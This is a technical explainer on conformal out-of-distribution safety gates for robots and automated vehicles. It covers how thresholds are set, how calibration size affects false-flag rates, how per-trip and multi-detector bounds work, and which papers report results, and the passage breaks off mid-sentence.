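# False Out-of-Distribution Flags from Conformal Safety Gates

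## How a conformal gate works and what counts as a false flag

An automated car can brake for a pedestrian who is crossing the road just as pedestrians did in its training recordings. The car's software would have predicted this person's path well, but the car brakes because a separate safety check compared the scene with a sample of ordinary scenes, scored it as slightly too unusual, and switched to a cautious backup plan. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) shows a similar mistake in simulation. The detector marks a normally behaving pedestrian as abnormal, and the car temporarily switches to a plan based on the worst case for where the pedestrian might go. The detector then reclassifies the pedestrian as normal, and the car resumes normal driving.

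Robots, drones and automated vehicles use learned components, mostly neural networks, to recognise objects or predict what other road users will do. These components tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data and can fail badly on others. An input is in-distribution, or valid, if it comes from the same source as the data used to build and calibrate the system, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. A conformal OOD gate is a safety check that runs alongside the learned component. It scores how unusual each new input looks and passes control to a fallback, such as braking, stopping or planning for the worst case, when the score is too high. A false flag occurs when the gate marks a valid input as OOD, and the false-flag rate is the share of valid inputs that it flags.

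The word "conformal" comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book. Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman were early in applying it to anomalies, in a 2011 conference paper on finding abnormal trajectories using a measure of how far apart two paths lie. The bibliography of *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes work on abnormal trajectories in surveillance and on OOD detectors for cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled machines such as cars and drones.

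The method is appealing because the designer can choose the false-flag rate in advance without knowing anything about the data's distribution. The rate can be low but not zero, because a target of zero makes the threshold infinite and the gate then never flags anything. A gate that produces some false flags may therefore be working as intended.

### From examples to a threshold

The designer splits a collection of valid examples in two. One part trains the learned component and whatever the gate uses to score inputs. The other part, the calibration set, stays out of training because a network usually performs better on its training examples than on new ones. If the designer set the threshold using scores from the training examples, those scores would be too low, making the threshold too low as well, and the gate would flag too many valid inputs.

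Contreras and colleagues used 110 recorded paths of pedestrians crossing a roadway, each 154 time steps long. They set aside ten paths for testing and drew one random data point from each of the other 100 for the calibration set. They then trained ten small neural networks on the rest of the data from those 100 paths. Each network predicts a pedestrian's next position from the previous 14 positions.

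The nonconformity score is any rule that assigns an input a single number, with higher numbers for stranger inputs. Contreras and colleagues measure how much their ten networks disagree, using the largest singular value of the covariance matrix of the ten predictions. Networks trained on the same paths tend to agree about a familiar kind of walk and disagree about an unfamiliar one. For images, one of the scores in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) is the distance between an image's internal representation in the network and the centre of a known class, scaled by how widely that class spreads. The direction of the scale varies between papers. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022), low scores mark outliers, so the formulas need to be reversed before comparing them with the ones here.

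With a score in hand, the designer computes it for all n calibration examples, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and takes the K-th smallest as the threshold, where

K = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Here α is the designer's target false-flag rate, and the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. The gate flags any new input whose score is above the threshold. Contreras and colleagues used n = 100 and K = 97, which corresponds to a target of 4/101, or just under 4%.

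Suppose there are 19 calibration scores and the target rate is 5%. Sorted, the scores are 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0, 4.7 and 6.2. The formula gives K = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest score, which here is the largest, 6.2. A new input that scores 5.0 passes, even though 18 of the 19 calibration examples scored lower. A new input that scores 6.5 goes to the fallback.

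At a target rate of 10%, K would be 18 and the threshold 4.7, so the gate would also flag the input at 5.0, even though the input itself has not changed. If the designer kept the 5% target but had only 18 calibration scores, K would be ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, one more than the number of scores. The usual convention then sets the threshold to infinity, and the gate never flags anything. A 5% target needs at least 19 calibration scores, and with exactly 19, a single example sets the threshold.

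Many papers state the same rule in terms of a conformal p-value, which is the rank of the new score among the calibration scores, written as a fraction:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means an unusual input, and the gate flags when p ≤ α. In the example, the input at 5.0 has one calibration score above it, so p = 2/20 = 0.10 and it passes. The input at 6.5 has none above it, so p = 1/20 = 0.05 and the gate flags it. The two rules always agree as long as the comparison includes equality, which matters in small samples. Karzanov and Detyniecki flag an input only when p < α. With 19 scores and a 5% level, their rule would never flag anything, because p cannot fall below 0.05.

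The response to a flag depends on the system. In the pedestrian simulations, the car has two controllers. While the score stays at or below the threshold, one controller plans around the path that the networks predict for the pedestrian. Once the score exceeds the threshold, the other takes over and, without using the networks' predictions, avoids every spot a person could reach by running at up to 4.5 metres per second. The software repeats the check each time the car replans, a little under five times a second.

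### What the guarantee covers

The formula for K comes from a counting argument. Adding the score of one new valid input to the 19 calibration scores makes 20 scores. If all 20 come from the same source and the order of collection doesn't matter, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank. Its chance of being the largest is therefore 1 in 20, which is where the 5% comes from. The argument uses only ranks, so the scores can follow any distribution. Ties between scores can only make flags rarer.

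The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new example would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition, though it is slightly weaker than independence. Successive moments of the same walk generally do not satisfy it, because a pedestrian's position a fraction of a second from now depends heavily on the current position. This is why Contreras and colleagues took one point from each path for calibration instead of whole paths.

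Under exchangeability, the gate flags a new valid input with probability at most α. If the scores have no ties, the probability is also more than α − 1/(n + 1), which follows from the two-sided bound that *Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2023) states for the general method. With a hundred or more calibration examples, a designer who sets α to 5% should expect a false-flag rate close to 5%. The designer has to choose a smaller α to lower that rate, because improving the score only changes which valid inputs the gate flags and how many OOD inputs it catches.

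This is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it holds on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, but an engineer has only one. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys one expensive data set, builds an outlier detector on it and wants to know how that detector will perform. The marginal guarantee applies to the average over many such companies, each with its own data set. Any one of them may have drawn a set that gives its gate a false-flag rate above α for as long as the set stays in use. A calibration-conditional guarantee covers the one set in hand, with a stated level of confidence, but reduces detection power somewhat. In the pedestrian simulations, the gate flagged 12 of 270 valid checks (4.4%), close to the target of about 4%.

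None of this limits missed detections, which are OOD inputs or dangers that the gate lets through. The threshold calculation uses no OOD examples, so it cannot predict how OOD inputs will score. In the invented example, an input from a quite different source might well score 3.0. Six calibration examples score higher, so p is 0.35 and the gate accepts the input.

Contreras and colleagues state that conformal prediction bounds only the false positives, and they measured the misses separately. Their OOD pedestrian walks normally for 1.3 seconds and then runs straight at the car to force a collision. The gate failed to flag the pedestrian in 20 of the 230 checks made after this change (8.7%), and all the misses fell in the first two checks after it. That is a good result, but it comes from ten simulations of one scripted attack. A pedestrian who behaved differently could produce a very different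 miss rate, even though the bound on false flags would not change.

How many OOD inputs a gate catches depends almost entirely on the score. As Angelopoulos and Bates point out, the conformal guarantee holds even for a useless score. If the score is random noise, a gate with a 5% target flags 5% of valid inputs, as guaranteed, but misses 95% of OOD inputs.

*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) reports a result close to this extreme. The experiment used flow models, which are generative networks that turn noise into an output by moving it along a path. Valid inputs lay on a spiral in the plane and invalid ones lay off it. Each gate's threshold targeted a 5% false-flag rate. The first gate used a standard model's own likelihood estimate as its score and accepted 97% of the invalid inputs. The second used a model retrained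 so that its paths had to bend for invalid inputs, took the amount of bending as its score, and accepted 4.6%. Both gates carried the same guarantee for valid inputs, so meeting the target rate is not evidence that a gate detects invalid ones.

Karzanov and Detyniecki found a similar spread between data sets. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random OOD input looks more unusual than a random valid one, so 50% is no better than chance. With conformal p-values, two of their three training variants reached about 99% on coloured digits and exactly 50% on photographs of dog breeds. They suspect that the calibration sets explain this gap more than the networks do. The digits had roughly 600 calibration examples per class, while the dogs had only 1,394 training images in total, before any split, so their p-values move in coarse steps. This conjecture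 is plausible, because the same networks did better on the dogs with an ordinary, non-conformal score.

### Three events that the literature runs together

Complaints about over-cautious gates often mix up separate problems, and the guarantee applies to only one of them.

From here on, a false flag means a flag on a valid input. For example, a pedestrian may be of the same kind as those in the data and walk as they did, but the gate flags the walk because it happens to score high. The target rate α limits only how often these false flags occur.

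Suppose instead that a camera system trained on clear mornings is used in the evening, and its position estimates stay as accurate as before. The evening images come from a different source, so flagging them is correct by the definition of OOD, but the resulting stop is unnecessary. This is a harmless-novelty flag. The target rate doesn't limit such flags, so a gate with a 5% false-flag rate may flag every evening image. The remedy is also different. Adding evening images to the training and calibration data makes evenings valid, whereas raising the threshold helps only by making the gate less sensitive to everything.

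Another remedy is to change the grounds for an alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) defines a fault as a perception error larger than the controller can tolerate, regardless of how familiar the image is. Under that definition, the evening stop is a false alarm. The paper's calibration uses recorded failures instead of valid inputs, so it bounds the rate of missed faults.

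Missed detections are the dangerous error because the learned component stays in charge when, for example, a runner heads for the car or rain ruins the position estimate. For any given score, lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false flags, so designers have to trade one against the other. Either error is easy to eliminate alone. A gate that never fires has no false flags, and Sinha and colleagues note that in their setting a monitor that always fires would trivially be safe but would disrupt normal operation for no reason.

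The terms for these errors vary across papers. Most authors treat "OOD" as the positive result, so a false flag is a false positive or false alarm. Others treat "valid" as the positive result, so a false flag is a false negative. Tsakonas and colleagues use the second convention in their metrics. They call the share of valid inputs flagged the false rejection rate, and their "false positive rate" is the share of invalid inputs that the gate accepts. The 4.6% above is one of these false positive rates, but it could be mistaken for a false-flag rate because it is close to the 5% target.

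The false-flag rate also differs from the share of flags that are false. That share, whose expected value is called the false discovery rate, depends on how rare OOD inputs are. In 1,000 checks that include 10 OOD inputs, a gate with a 5% false-flag rate that catches all 10 will also flag about 50 of the 990 valid ones, so about five out of six flags are false. An operator may conclude that the gate is broken even though it is working as specified. Bates and colleagues develop separate procedures to control this share when an analyst tests many inputs together.

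### Latching and recoverable gates

The harm a false flag does depends partly on whether the system can reverse it. The gate of Contreras and colleagues is recoverable. The car repeats the check each time it replans and returns to its normal controller as soon as the score drops to the threshold or below, so a false flag causes a short spell of over-cautious driving. Such a gate could also return control while the danger persists, but this did not happen in the ten simulated attacks. Once the gate had flagged the running pedestrian, it kept flagging to the end.

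A latching gate commits the system to its fallback response at the first flag, for the rest of the run. Sinha and colleagues built one for systems that depend on a camera, such as a delivery drone. When their monitor raises its first alarm, the controller stops using the camera-based estimate, carries out a fallback plan prepared one step earlier, and then follows a recovery policy, such as staying on the ground after landing in a safe field. Their algorithm has no step that returns to normal flight, which is sensible for a drone that has lost track of its position.

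The same false-flag rate has different consequences for recoverable and latching gates. With a recoverable gate, a 4% rate per check means that about one valid check in 25 triggers unneeded caution. With a latching gate, a single false flag ends the mission, so what matters is the chance of at least one false flag per trajectory, which may contain hundreds of checks.

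## Theory of a single check: threshold, calibration size and the false-flag rate

A false flag over a whole trajectory starts with a false flag at one check, and the target rate α sets the probability of a false flag at one check only on average. A particular gate's rate can differ from α. The likely size of the difference depends mostly on the number of calibration examples, and an exact formula gives it when the examples are independent.

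### Why the gate rejects valid inputs by design

Since a valid input's score is equally likely to hold any rank, its conformal p-value is, without ties, equally likely to be any of the n + 1 values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The number of these values at or below α, where the gate flags, is

ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, so the chance of a false flag is ℓ/(n + 1). This equals α when (n + 1)α is a whole number and falls a little short of it otherwise.

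This calculation does not depend on how dangerous the input is or how well the learned component would have handled it. The rule rejects inputs that fall in the top ℓ of the n + 1 ranks. Valid inputs fall there at a fixed rate even if all of them are harmless, so the target rate is effectively a quota for rejecting them.

The check flags the valid inputs that score highest, so it flags some kinds of valid input much more often than others. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows this with an experiment on 4,601 messages, some spam and some ordinary email. He trained a classifier on 2,602 of them, calibrated on 999 and tested on 1,000, with a target error rate of 5%. The task was classification, not OOD detection, but an error there is equivalent to a false flag, since it meant that a message with its correct label had a p-value of 5% or less.

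Over eight random splits of the data, the error rate averaged 5.75% overall, but it was 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam. When Vovk calibrated each class against its own examples, the averages became 5.10% and 5.15%. The designer of a gate could do the same for groups such as day and night images, but this would mean dividing the calibration set. Vovk advises keeping at least about 100 examples in the typical group.

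### How far one gate's rate can stray

For any score s, some share of valid inputs scores higher than s. The designer doesn't know this share, but it exists, and for the threshold it is exactly the gate's true false-flag rate. Now replace each calibration score by the share of valid inputs that score higher than it does. If the scores are continuous and the examples are independent draws, the n replacements are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. (One valid input in ten belongs to the top tenth, and so on for every other fraction.)

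The threshold is the K-th smallest calibration score, which is also the ℓ-th largest, since K = n + 1 − ℓ. The gate's true rate is therefore the ℓ-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Statisticians call ranked values like this order statistics. For the ℓ-th smallest to fall at x, one number must land at x, ℓ − 1 must land below it and n − ℓ above it. Counting the ways this can happen gives the density

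f(x) = n! / ((ℓ − 1)! (n − ℓ)!) · x^(ℓ−1) · (1 − x)^(n−ℓ),

which is the Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. Vovk derived the law in an equivalent form, noting that it also follows from older results on tolerance regions, and Bates and colleagues restated it for outlier detectors. Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1). When (n + 1)α is a whole number, its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so the standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of n.

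The true rate exceeds x exactly when fewer than ℓ of the n random numbers fall below x, and the number that do follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability x. With 19 calibration scores and a 5% target, ℓ is 1, so the rate exceeds 10% only if all 19 numbers are above 0.1. The probability of this is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. Roughly one in seven designers who calibrate with 19 examples will therefore get a gate that flags valid inputs at more than twice the requested rate. Most of the others will get a gate that flags valid inputs less often than requested, since the median rate is only 3.6%.

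The same rule gives the spread for larger calibration sets at a 5% target:

| Calibration scores | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that it exceeds 7.5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.06% | practically zero |

For the pedestrian gate of Contreras and colleagues, the law gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points around the 4% target. Their measured rate of 4.4% is therefore consistent with the target, as 2% or 6% would also have been. They also checked the law in simulation.

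A measured rate varies more than the true one because the test set, like the calibration set, is finite. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), a paper on fast approximations to slow simulations, describes the measured rate as a binomial variable whose probability is drawn from a Beta distribution. The binomial variation becomes negligible only with about a million test examples.

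In Vovk's spam experiment, the calibration set of 999 messages and the test set of 1,000 each add a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points to the error rate, or about 1.0 combined. The eight splits gave error rates from 4.1% to 7.7%. The highest is almost three standard deviations above the target, which is high even for the worst of eight splits. Vovk concluded that the results did not grossly violate the guarantee and reported that other random seeds usually gave fewer errors. All eight splits reuse the same 4,601 messages, so they are weaker evidence than eight separate data sets would be.

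The average guarantee requires only exchangeability, but the Beta law for a single calibration set requires independent draws from one source (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Without independence, the sample's 95th percentile may not approach the true one as the sample grows. For example, a hundred camera frames from five drives may carry little more information than five frames.

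The law also depends on keeping calibration data out of training. Designers with little data might prefer full conformal prediction, which uses every example for both training and calibration. It keeps the average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the data set produces a predictor that is wrong on every future input. The average guarantee still holds because the other data sets produce predictors with almost no errors. Their score is contrived, and they expect practical ones to behave better, but no general theorem rules the problem out.

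### How many calibration examples a target needs

If n is below 1/α − 1, then ℓ is 0 and the gate never flags, which is why a 5% target needs at least 19 examples. A 1% target needs 99 and a 0.1% target needs 999. With 998, the 0.1% gate would raise no false flags in any test on valid data, but it would also miss every OOD input. The same limit appears in the p-value, which can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1) however strange the input is. Bates and colleagues attribute this limit to assuming nothing about the distribution. A method with an accurate model of the valid data could draw much stronger conclusions from one extreme input.

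The minimum of 1/α − 1 calibration examples makes a flag possible, but at that size the standard deviation of the true false-flag rate is about as large as its mean. Rounding also matters at these sizes. With 38 examples and a 5% target, ℓ is still 1 and the average rate is 1/39, or 2.6%. One more example raises ℓ to 2 and the average to 5%. A gate with a small calibration set can therefore have an average false-flag rate below the target and still have a real chance of exceeding it.

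The usual advice to collect about 1,000 calibration examples comes from *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), an earlier version of the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates. The calculation behind it assumes a 10% target. With 1,000 examples, the true rate then typically falls between 8% and 12%.

Safety gates often need a false-flag target below 10%, especially if they latch or run many checks per trip, and a lower target requires more calibration data. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration examples and a target of α, the spread of the true false-flag rate relative to the target is roughly 1/√(nα). Relative precision therefore depends on nα, the number of calibration scores expected above the threshold. They remark that with a 1% target and 1,600 examples, a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible. By the binomial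 rule, the chance is about 3%. A designer with a 1% target needs about 10,000 examples to match the relative precision of 1,000 examples at a 10% target.

Many engineering projects can't collect that many calibration examples. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) give the example of predicting structural failure in aircraft, where an engineer wants a separate error estimate for each region of the airframe but costly simulations provide little data for some regions. They argue that the average guarantee gives little information about a predictor calibrated on such a small set, and propose replacing it with a probabilistic statement about the single predictor in use. They study prediction intervals, but a gate with a separate calibration set for each weather condition or site has the same problem.

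### What a stricter target does to missed detections

Lowering α makes a gate miss more OOD inputs, and the size of the increase depends on how much the scores of valid and OOD inputs overlap. As an invented example, suppose that valid scores follow a standard normal distribution and OOD scores follow the same distribution shifted up by two standard deviations. At a 10% false-flag target, the gate misses 24% of OOD inputs. It misses 36% at 5%, 63% at 1% and 86% at 0.1%. Cutting false flags from one check in 20 to one in 1,000 therefore reduces the share of OOD inputs caught from 64% to 14%. With a shift of five standard deviations, the gate would miss only about 3% at the 0.1% target, so a low target is practical only when the score separates the two groups well.

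Vovk works through the same trade-off for spam filters. The designer first sets the largest tolerable share of real email lost to the spam folder, then minimises the spam that gets through. This order makes sense for email, where losing a real message is the worse error. A conformal safety gate uses the same order, even though missing a danger is often worse than braking unnecessarily. Its designer fixes the rate of unnecessary braking in advance and accepts whatever rate of missed dangers results from the score.

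Choosing α well therefore requires some OOD examples, or at least realistic stand-ins, to estimate the misses at several candidate values. Vovk similarly warns against relying on a fixed level such as the standard 5% and recommends looking at several. However, a guarantee for one threshold chosen beforehand no longer applies to a threshold chosen as the most attractive of several compared on the same calibration set.

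### Guarantees for the calibration set in use

A designer who wants confidence in a particular gate can get it by setting a stricter threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which the designer fixes a single rate beforehand. To be 90% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, the designer runs the ordinary procedure at a lower target α′, chosen so that the chance of a rate above 5% is at most 10% under the Beta law. With 1,000 calibration scores, the threshold moves from the 50th highest score to the 41st, so α′ is about 4.1%. With 100 scores, it moves from the 5th highest to the 2nd, so α′ is about 2%. In the bell-curve example, misses rise from 36% to about 40% with 1,000 scores and to about 52% with 100.

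This guarantee also has a higher minimum size. Even the highest calibration score is a safe enough threshold only if 0.95^n is at most 10%, which requires 45 examples, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. Vovk gives a simpler formula as well,

α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. He calls it somewhat crude, and for low targets it is. With 1,000 scores and δ = 10%, it lowers a 5% target to 1.6%, and with 460 or fewer it gives no usable target at all. The exact binomial calculation takes a computer no noticeable time, so there is little reason to use the formula for a real gate.

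Bates and colleagues seek a stronger guarantee that covers every threshold at once, using calibration-conditional p-values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the share of valid inputs with a p-value at or below t is no more than t, for every t between 0 and 1. A designer can therefore compare thresholds after seeing the calibration scores without losing the guarantee. The method uses a table to replace each ordinary, or marginal, p-value with a larger one. The table comes from a band that all n sorted uniform random numbers stay under with probability 1 − δ.

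With 1,000 calibration scores and δ = 10%, one version of the table, based on the generalised Simes inequality, raises a marginal p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible one, about 0.001, to 0.0046. An older inequality for distribution functions adds about 0.04 to every p-value, which matters most for the small p-values that decide whether to flag.

For a single check, a gate that flags when the adjusted p-value is at most 5% flags exactly the same inputs as an ordinary gate with some lower target. Bates and colleagues call this lower target the effective level, and it measures the loss from the adjustment without any assumption about OOD data. With 1,000 calibration scores, their formula for the Simes version gives an effective level of about 3.3%, compared with the 4.1% that a guarantee for one threshold requires. More calibration data raises the Simes version's effective level,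 but never above about 3.75%, so they also built a version by simulation. The simulated version closely matches the Simes version in small samples, and its effective level approaches the full 5% in large ones.

Their experiments test many inputs together and control the false discovery rate, so the results don't translate directly into a false-flag rate for a single check. In the simulations, they generated 100 independent data sets, each with 1,000 training and 1,000 calibration examples, and set a 10% target for the false discovery rate. With marginal p-values, the rate met the target on average but exceeded it for many individual data sets. With calibration-conditional p-values, it met the target for at least 90 of the 100, as expected from the choice of δ.

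On seven public benchmarks with a 20% target, the loss in detection varied widely. The share of outliers found fell from 68% to 61% for credit-card fraud, from 98.1% to 98.0% on a space shuttle data set, and from 42% to 10% on a digits data set. The digits benchmark had only about 1,100 calibration examples, compared with 2,000 for the other two, and its outliers were already hard to find.

These losses probably overstate what a gate that judges one input at a time would lose. Procedures for many simultaneous tests often depend on very small p-values, and the adjustment multiplies the smallest of these by more than four, but a p-value of 0.025 by only about 1.5. A gate with a 5% target and 1,000 calibration scores would lose relatively little from a guarantee that holds for its actual calibration set. With 100 scores, it may be better to collect more data instead.

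### Bad luck or a broken assumption

The Beta law also gives a way to judge a gate that seems to reject too much. Suppose a gate with 100 calibration scores and a 5% target has a true false-flag rate above 15%. The chance of an unlucky calibration set producing a rate this high is about 0.04%, or one in 2,350, which is the probability that at most four of 100 uniform random numbers fall below 0.15. In almost any real project, a violated assumption is a more plausible explanation. The calibration examples may come from a different source than the inputs the system now receives, they may depend on each other, or the software may contain an error.

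A high false-flag rate is much stronger evidence of a problem when the calibration set is large. With 19 calibration scores, the true rate exceeds 15% by chance about 4.6% of the time, so a rate that high would justify only a suspicion. With 1,000 scores, even 8% would be strong evidence that something is wrong.

An engineer sees a count of flags instead of the true rate, and has to allow for the finite test. If the assumptions hold for the gate with 100 calibration scores, the combined Beta and binomial calculation gives a probability of about 0.4% that it flags at least 16 of 100 new valid inputs. That is ten times the figure for the true rate but still small. The calculation assumes that the 100 test inputs are independent. If they are successive frames from one drive, a single odd scene can produce all 16 flags, which would then be weak evidence that the gate's assumptions fail. The test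 inputs must also be valid, so someone has to establish, without using the gate's verdict, that they come from the intended source.

A reshuffling test can distinguish between some of the explanations. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends pooling the calibration scores with scores from other held-out valid data, then repeatedly splitting the pool at random, recalibrating on one part and measuring the false-flag rate on the other. If the average rate differs from the target by more than the formulas allow, the implementation has a fault. The scores need computing only once, so the test takes little compute even for a large network.

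Passing this test does not show that the gate will meet its target false-flag rate in deployment. Random splitting makes the two parts exchangeable even when the whole pool is out of date or its frames depend on each other. The engineer also needs valid inputs collected on separate occasions where the system now operates. If the gate meets its target on the reshuffled data but flags 30% of these new inputs, the code is probably fine and the calibration set no longer represents the inputs the system receives.

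## Theory of repeated checks: from one input to a whole trip

A gate that meets its per-check target exactly can still raise many false flags over a trip because it makes many checks. A car that checks its surroundings five times a second makes 300 checks a minute. At a false-flag rate of 4% per check, it raises 12 false flags a minute on average if every input is valid.

### From a rate per check to a rate per trip

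If each of m checks on valid inputs has a probability α of a false flag, the expected number of false flags is m × α. This holds even if the checks depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

The chance of at least one false flag does depend on how the checks are related. If they are independent, the gate stays silent for the whole trip only if it stays silent m times in a row, so the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − α)^m. At 1% per check, this comes to 63% over 100 checks:

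| Independent checks on a trip | Chance of a false flag at 5% per check | At 1% per check | At 0.1% per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically certain | practically certain | 63% |

If the 100 checks all see nearly the same scene, such as a parked car's view of an empty street, they will nearly all pass or nearly all fail together, so the chance of at least one flag stays close to 1%. The expected number of flags is still one, because the rare trip that has a flag has about 100 of them. Real trips fall somewhere between these cases. However the checks depend on one another, the chance of at least one flag is never more than m × α.

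For a recoverable gate, the expected number of flags is more useful, because the total time lost to caution grows roughly in proportion to m × α. Dependence between checks only changes whether the car brakes briefly many times or drives slowly for one long stretch.

For a latching gate, the chance of at least one flag during a trip matters most. If checks are independent and each has a 1% chance of a false flag, half of all valid trips would be ended by the 69th check, which is about 14 seconds at five checks a second.

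These figures treat the gate's true rate as exactly 1%, but all the checks on a trip share one threshold from one finite calibration set. With 99 calibration scores, the minimum for a 1% target, the gate flags only inputs that score above all 99. If the trip's 100 inputs are independent draws from the same source, each of the 199 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of at least one flag is 100/199, or about 50%, averaged over calibration sets. This is below 63% because the flags are concentrated in gates whose calibration sets happened to set the threshold too low, and those gates raise several flags per trip.

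### Calibrating on whole trajectories

A designer can limit the chance of any false flag on a trip by dividing the allowance among the checks. For a 5% limit over 100 checks, each check gets a target of 0.05%. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works however the checks depend on each other, because the chance of at least one flag can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. However, a 0.05% target requires at least 1,999 calibration examples. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the checks overlap.

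Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how much of the allowance goes unused. They monitored not a vehicle but an image generator, which turns noise into a picture in 18 steps. During those steps, a detector tries to predict whether the finished picture will copy a training image. A false alarm is an alarm during a run whose finished picture does not copy one.

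With a 5% target per run, the Bonferroni correction produced false alarms in only 2.1% of such runs for one score and 1.7% for another. With 383 calibration runs, the false-alarm rate at each step is 1/384, or 0.26%, and 18 independent steps at that rate would produce false alarms in 4.6% of runs. The 18 dependent steps therefore produced about as many false alarms as seven or eight independent ones would have.

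The tested alternative calibrates on whole trajectories. For each calibration trajectory, the designer computes the score at every moment and keeps only the highest. The threshold is the K-th smallest of these maxima, where K comes from the same formula as before, except that n now counts trajectories. With 19 calibration trajectories and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest score reached on any of them.

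A new trajectory triggers at least one flag exactly when its maximum score exceeds the threshold. If the new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, this happens with probability at most α. Scores within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way, because only whole trajectories need to be exchangeable.

In the image experiment, trajectory calibration gave false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 5.0%, close to the 5% allowed. It needs at least 19 calibration runs, compared with 359 for the Bonferroni correction over 18 steps. Both methods caught more than 99% of the copied pictures, but trajectory calibration caught them earlier. Noise falls as the picture forms, so a higher noise level means an earlier decision. With one score, the average noise level at the decision was 7.7 for trajectory calibration and 4.9 for Bonferroni. With the other, it was 5.4 and 5.3.

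*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies the same construction to robots that follow learned behaviour. It bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run, up to a fixed maximum length. The score has more chances to reach a high value in a longer run, so a threshold set from ten-minute trips isn't valid for hour-long trips.

A single threshold for the whole trip can also be too insensitive during the quiet parts. If valid scores always rise at junctions, the junctions determine the threshold, and a strange input on an open road may stay below it. To avoid this, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that varies over time. One group of calibration trajectories provides the average score at each step. A second group provides the largest rescaled deviation from that average on each trajectory, and these maxima set the width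 of the band. The per-trajectory bound still holds because calibration uses one maximum per trajectory. It would not hold if the designer calibrated each time step separately at the full target rate, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) points out.

Trajectory calibration gets fewer calibration points from the same recordings than an ordinary per-check gate does. A hundred recorded trips provide 100 points, even if they contain 100,000 frames. The Beta law then depends on the number of independent trips, so 19 trips leave the same wide spread around a 5% target as 19 single examples did.

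The threshold is also higher, which delays detection. In the earlier example, where valid and OOD scores follow bell curves two standard deviations apart, a gate with a 5% false-flag rate per check catches 64% of OOD inputs at each check. To keep the chance of any false flag over 100 independent checks at 5%, the threshold must rise from 1.64 to about 3.28, and the gate then catches only 10% per check. The average wait for the first correct flag grows from 1.6 checks to ten. At five checks a second, that is an increase from about a third of a second to two seconds. Dependence between valid checks would lower the trajectory threshold and shorten the wait, but two seconds can be too long when a pedestrian runs towards a car.

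### Combining several detectors

Running several detectors on the same input creates the same problem within a single check. If an input must pass three gates and each flags 5% of valid inputs, up to 15% of valid inputs fail. The total is 15% if no two gates flag the same valid input, 14.3% if the gates are independent, and 5% if they always agree.

If the system acts only when all three gates alarm, its false-flag rate can't exceed the lowest of the three gates' individual rates. If the gates were independent, the rate would be about one in 8,000. But an OOD input gets through if any one gate misses it.

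*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (Ali, 2026) uses three gates in a system that suggests how a person could change an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. A suggested profile had to pass all three gates, each calibrated at 5%. Ali notes that the calibration gives no joint guarantee. On real records from a census data set, the gates individually flagged 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4%, so the share flagged by at least one gate could be anywhere from 7.1% to 17.9%. The test records were all cases with a favourable outcome, so they may also differ somewhat from the calibration data.

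Giving each of K detectors a target of α/K restores the overall limit. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) developed a procedure that can be more sensitive when several detectors respond together. They also explain that a designer shouldn't simply add the scores, because an OOD input that raises one score and lowers another by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged.

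Their procedure computes one conformal p-value per score and sorts the K values from smallest to largest. It flags the input if, for any i from 1 to K, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

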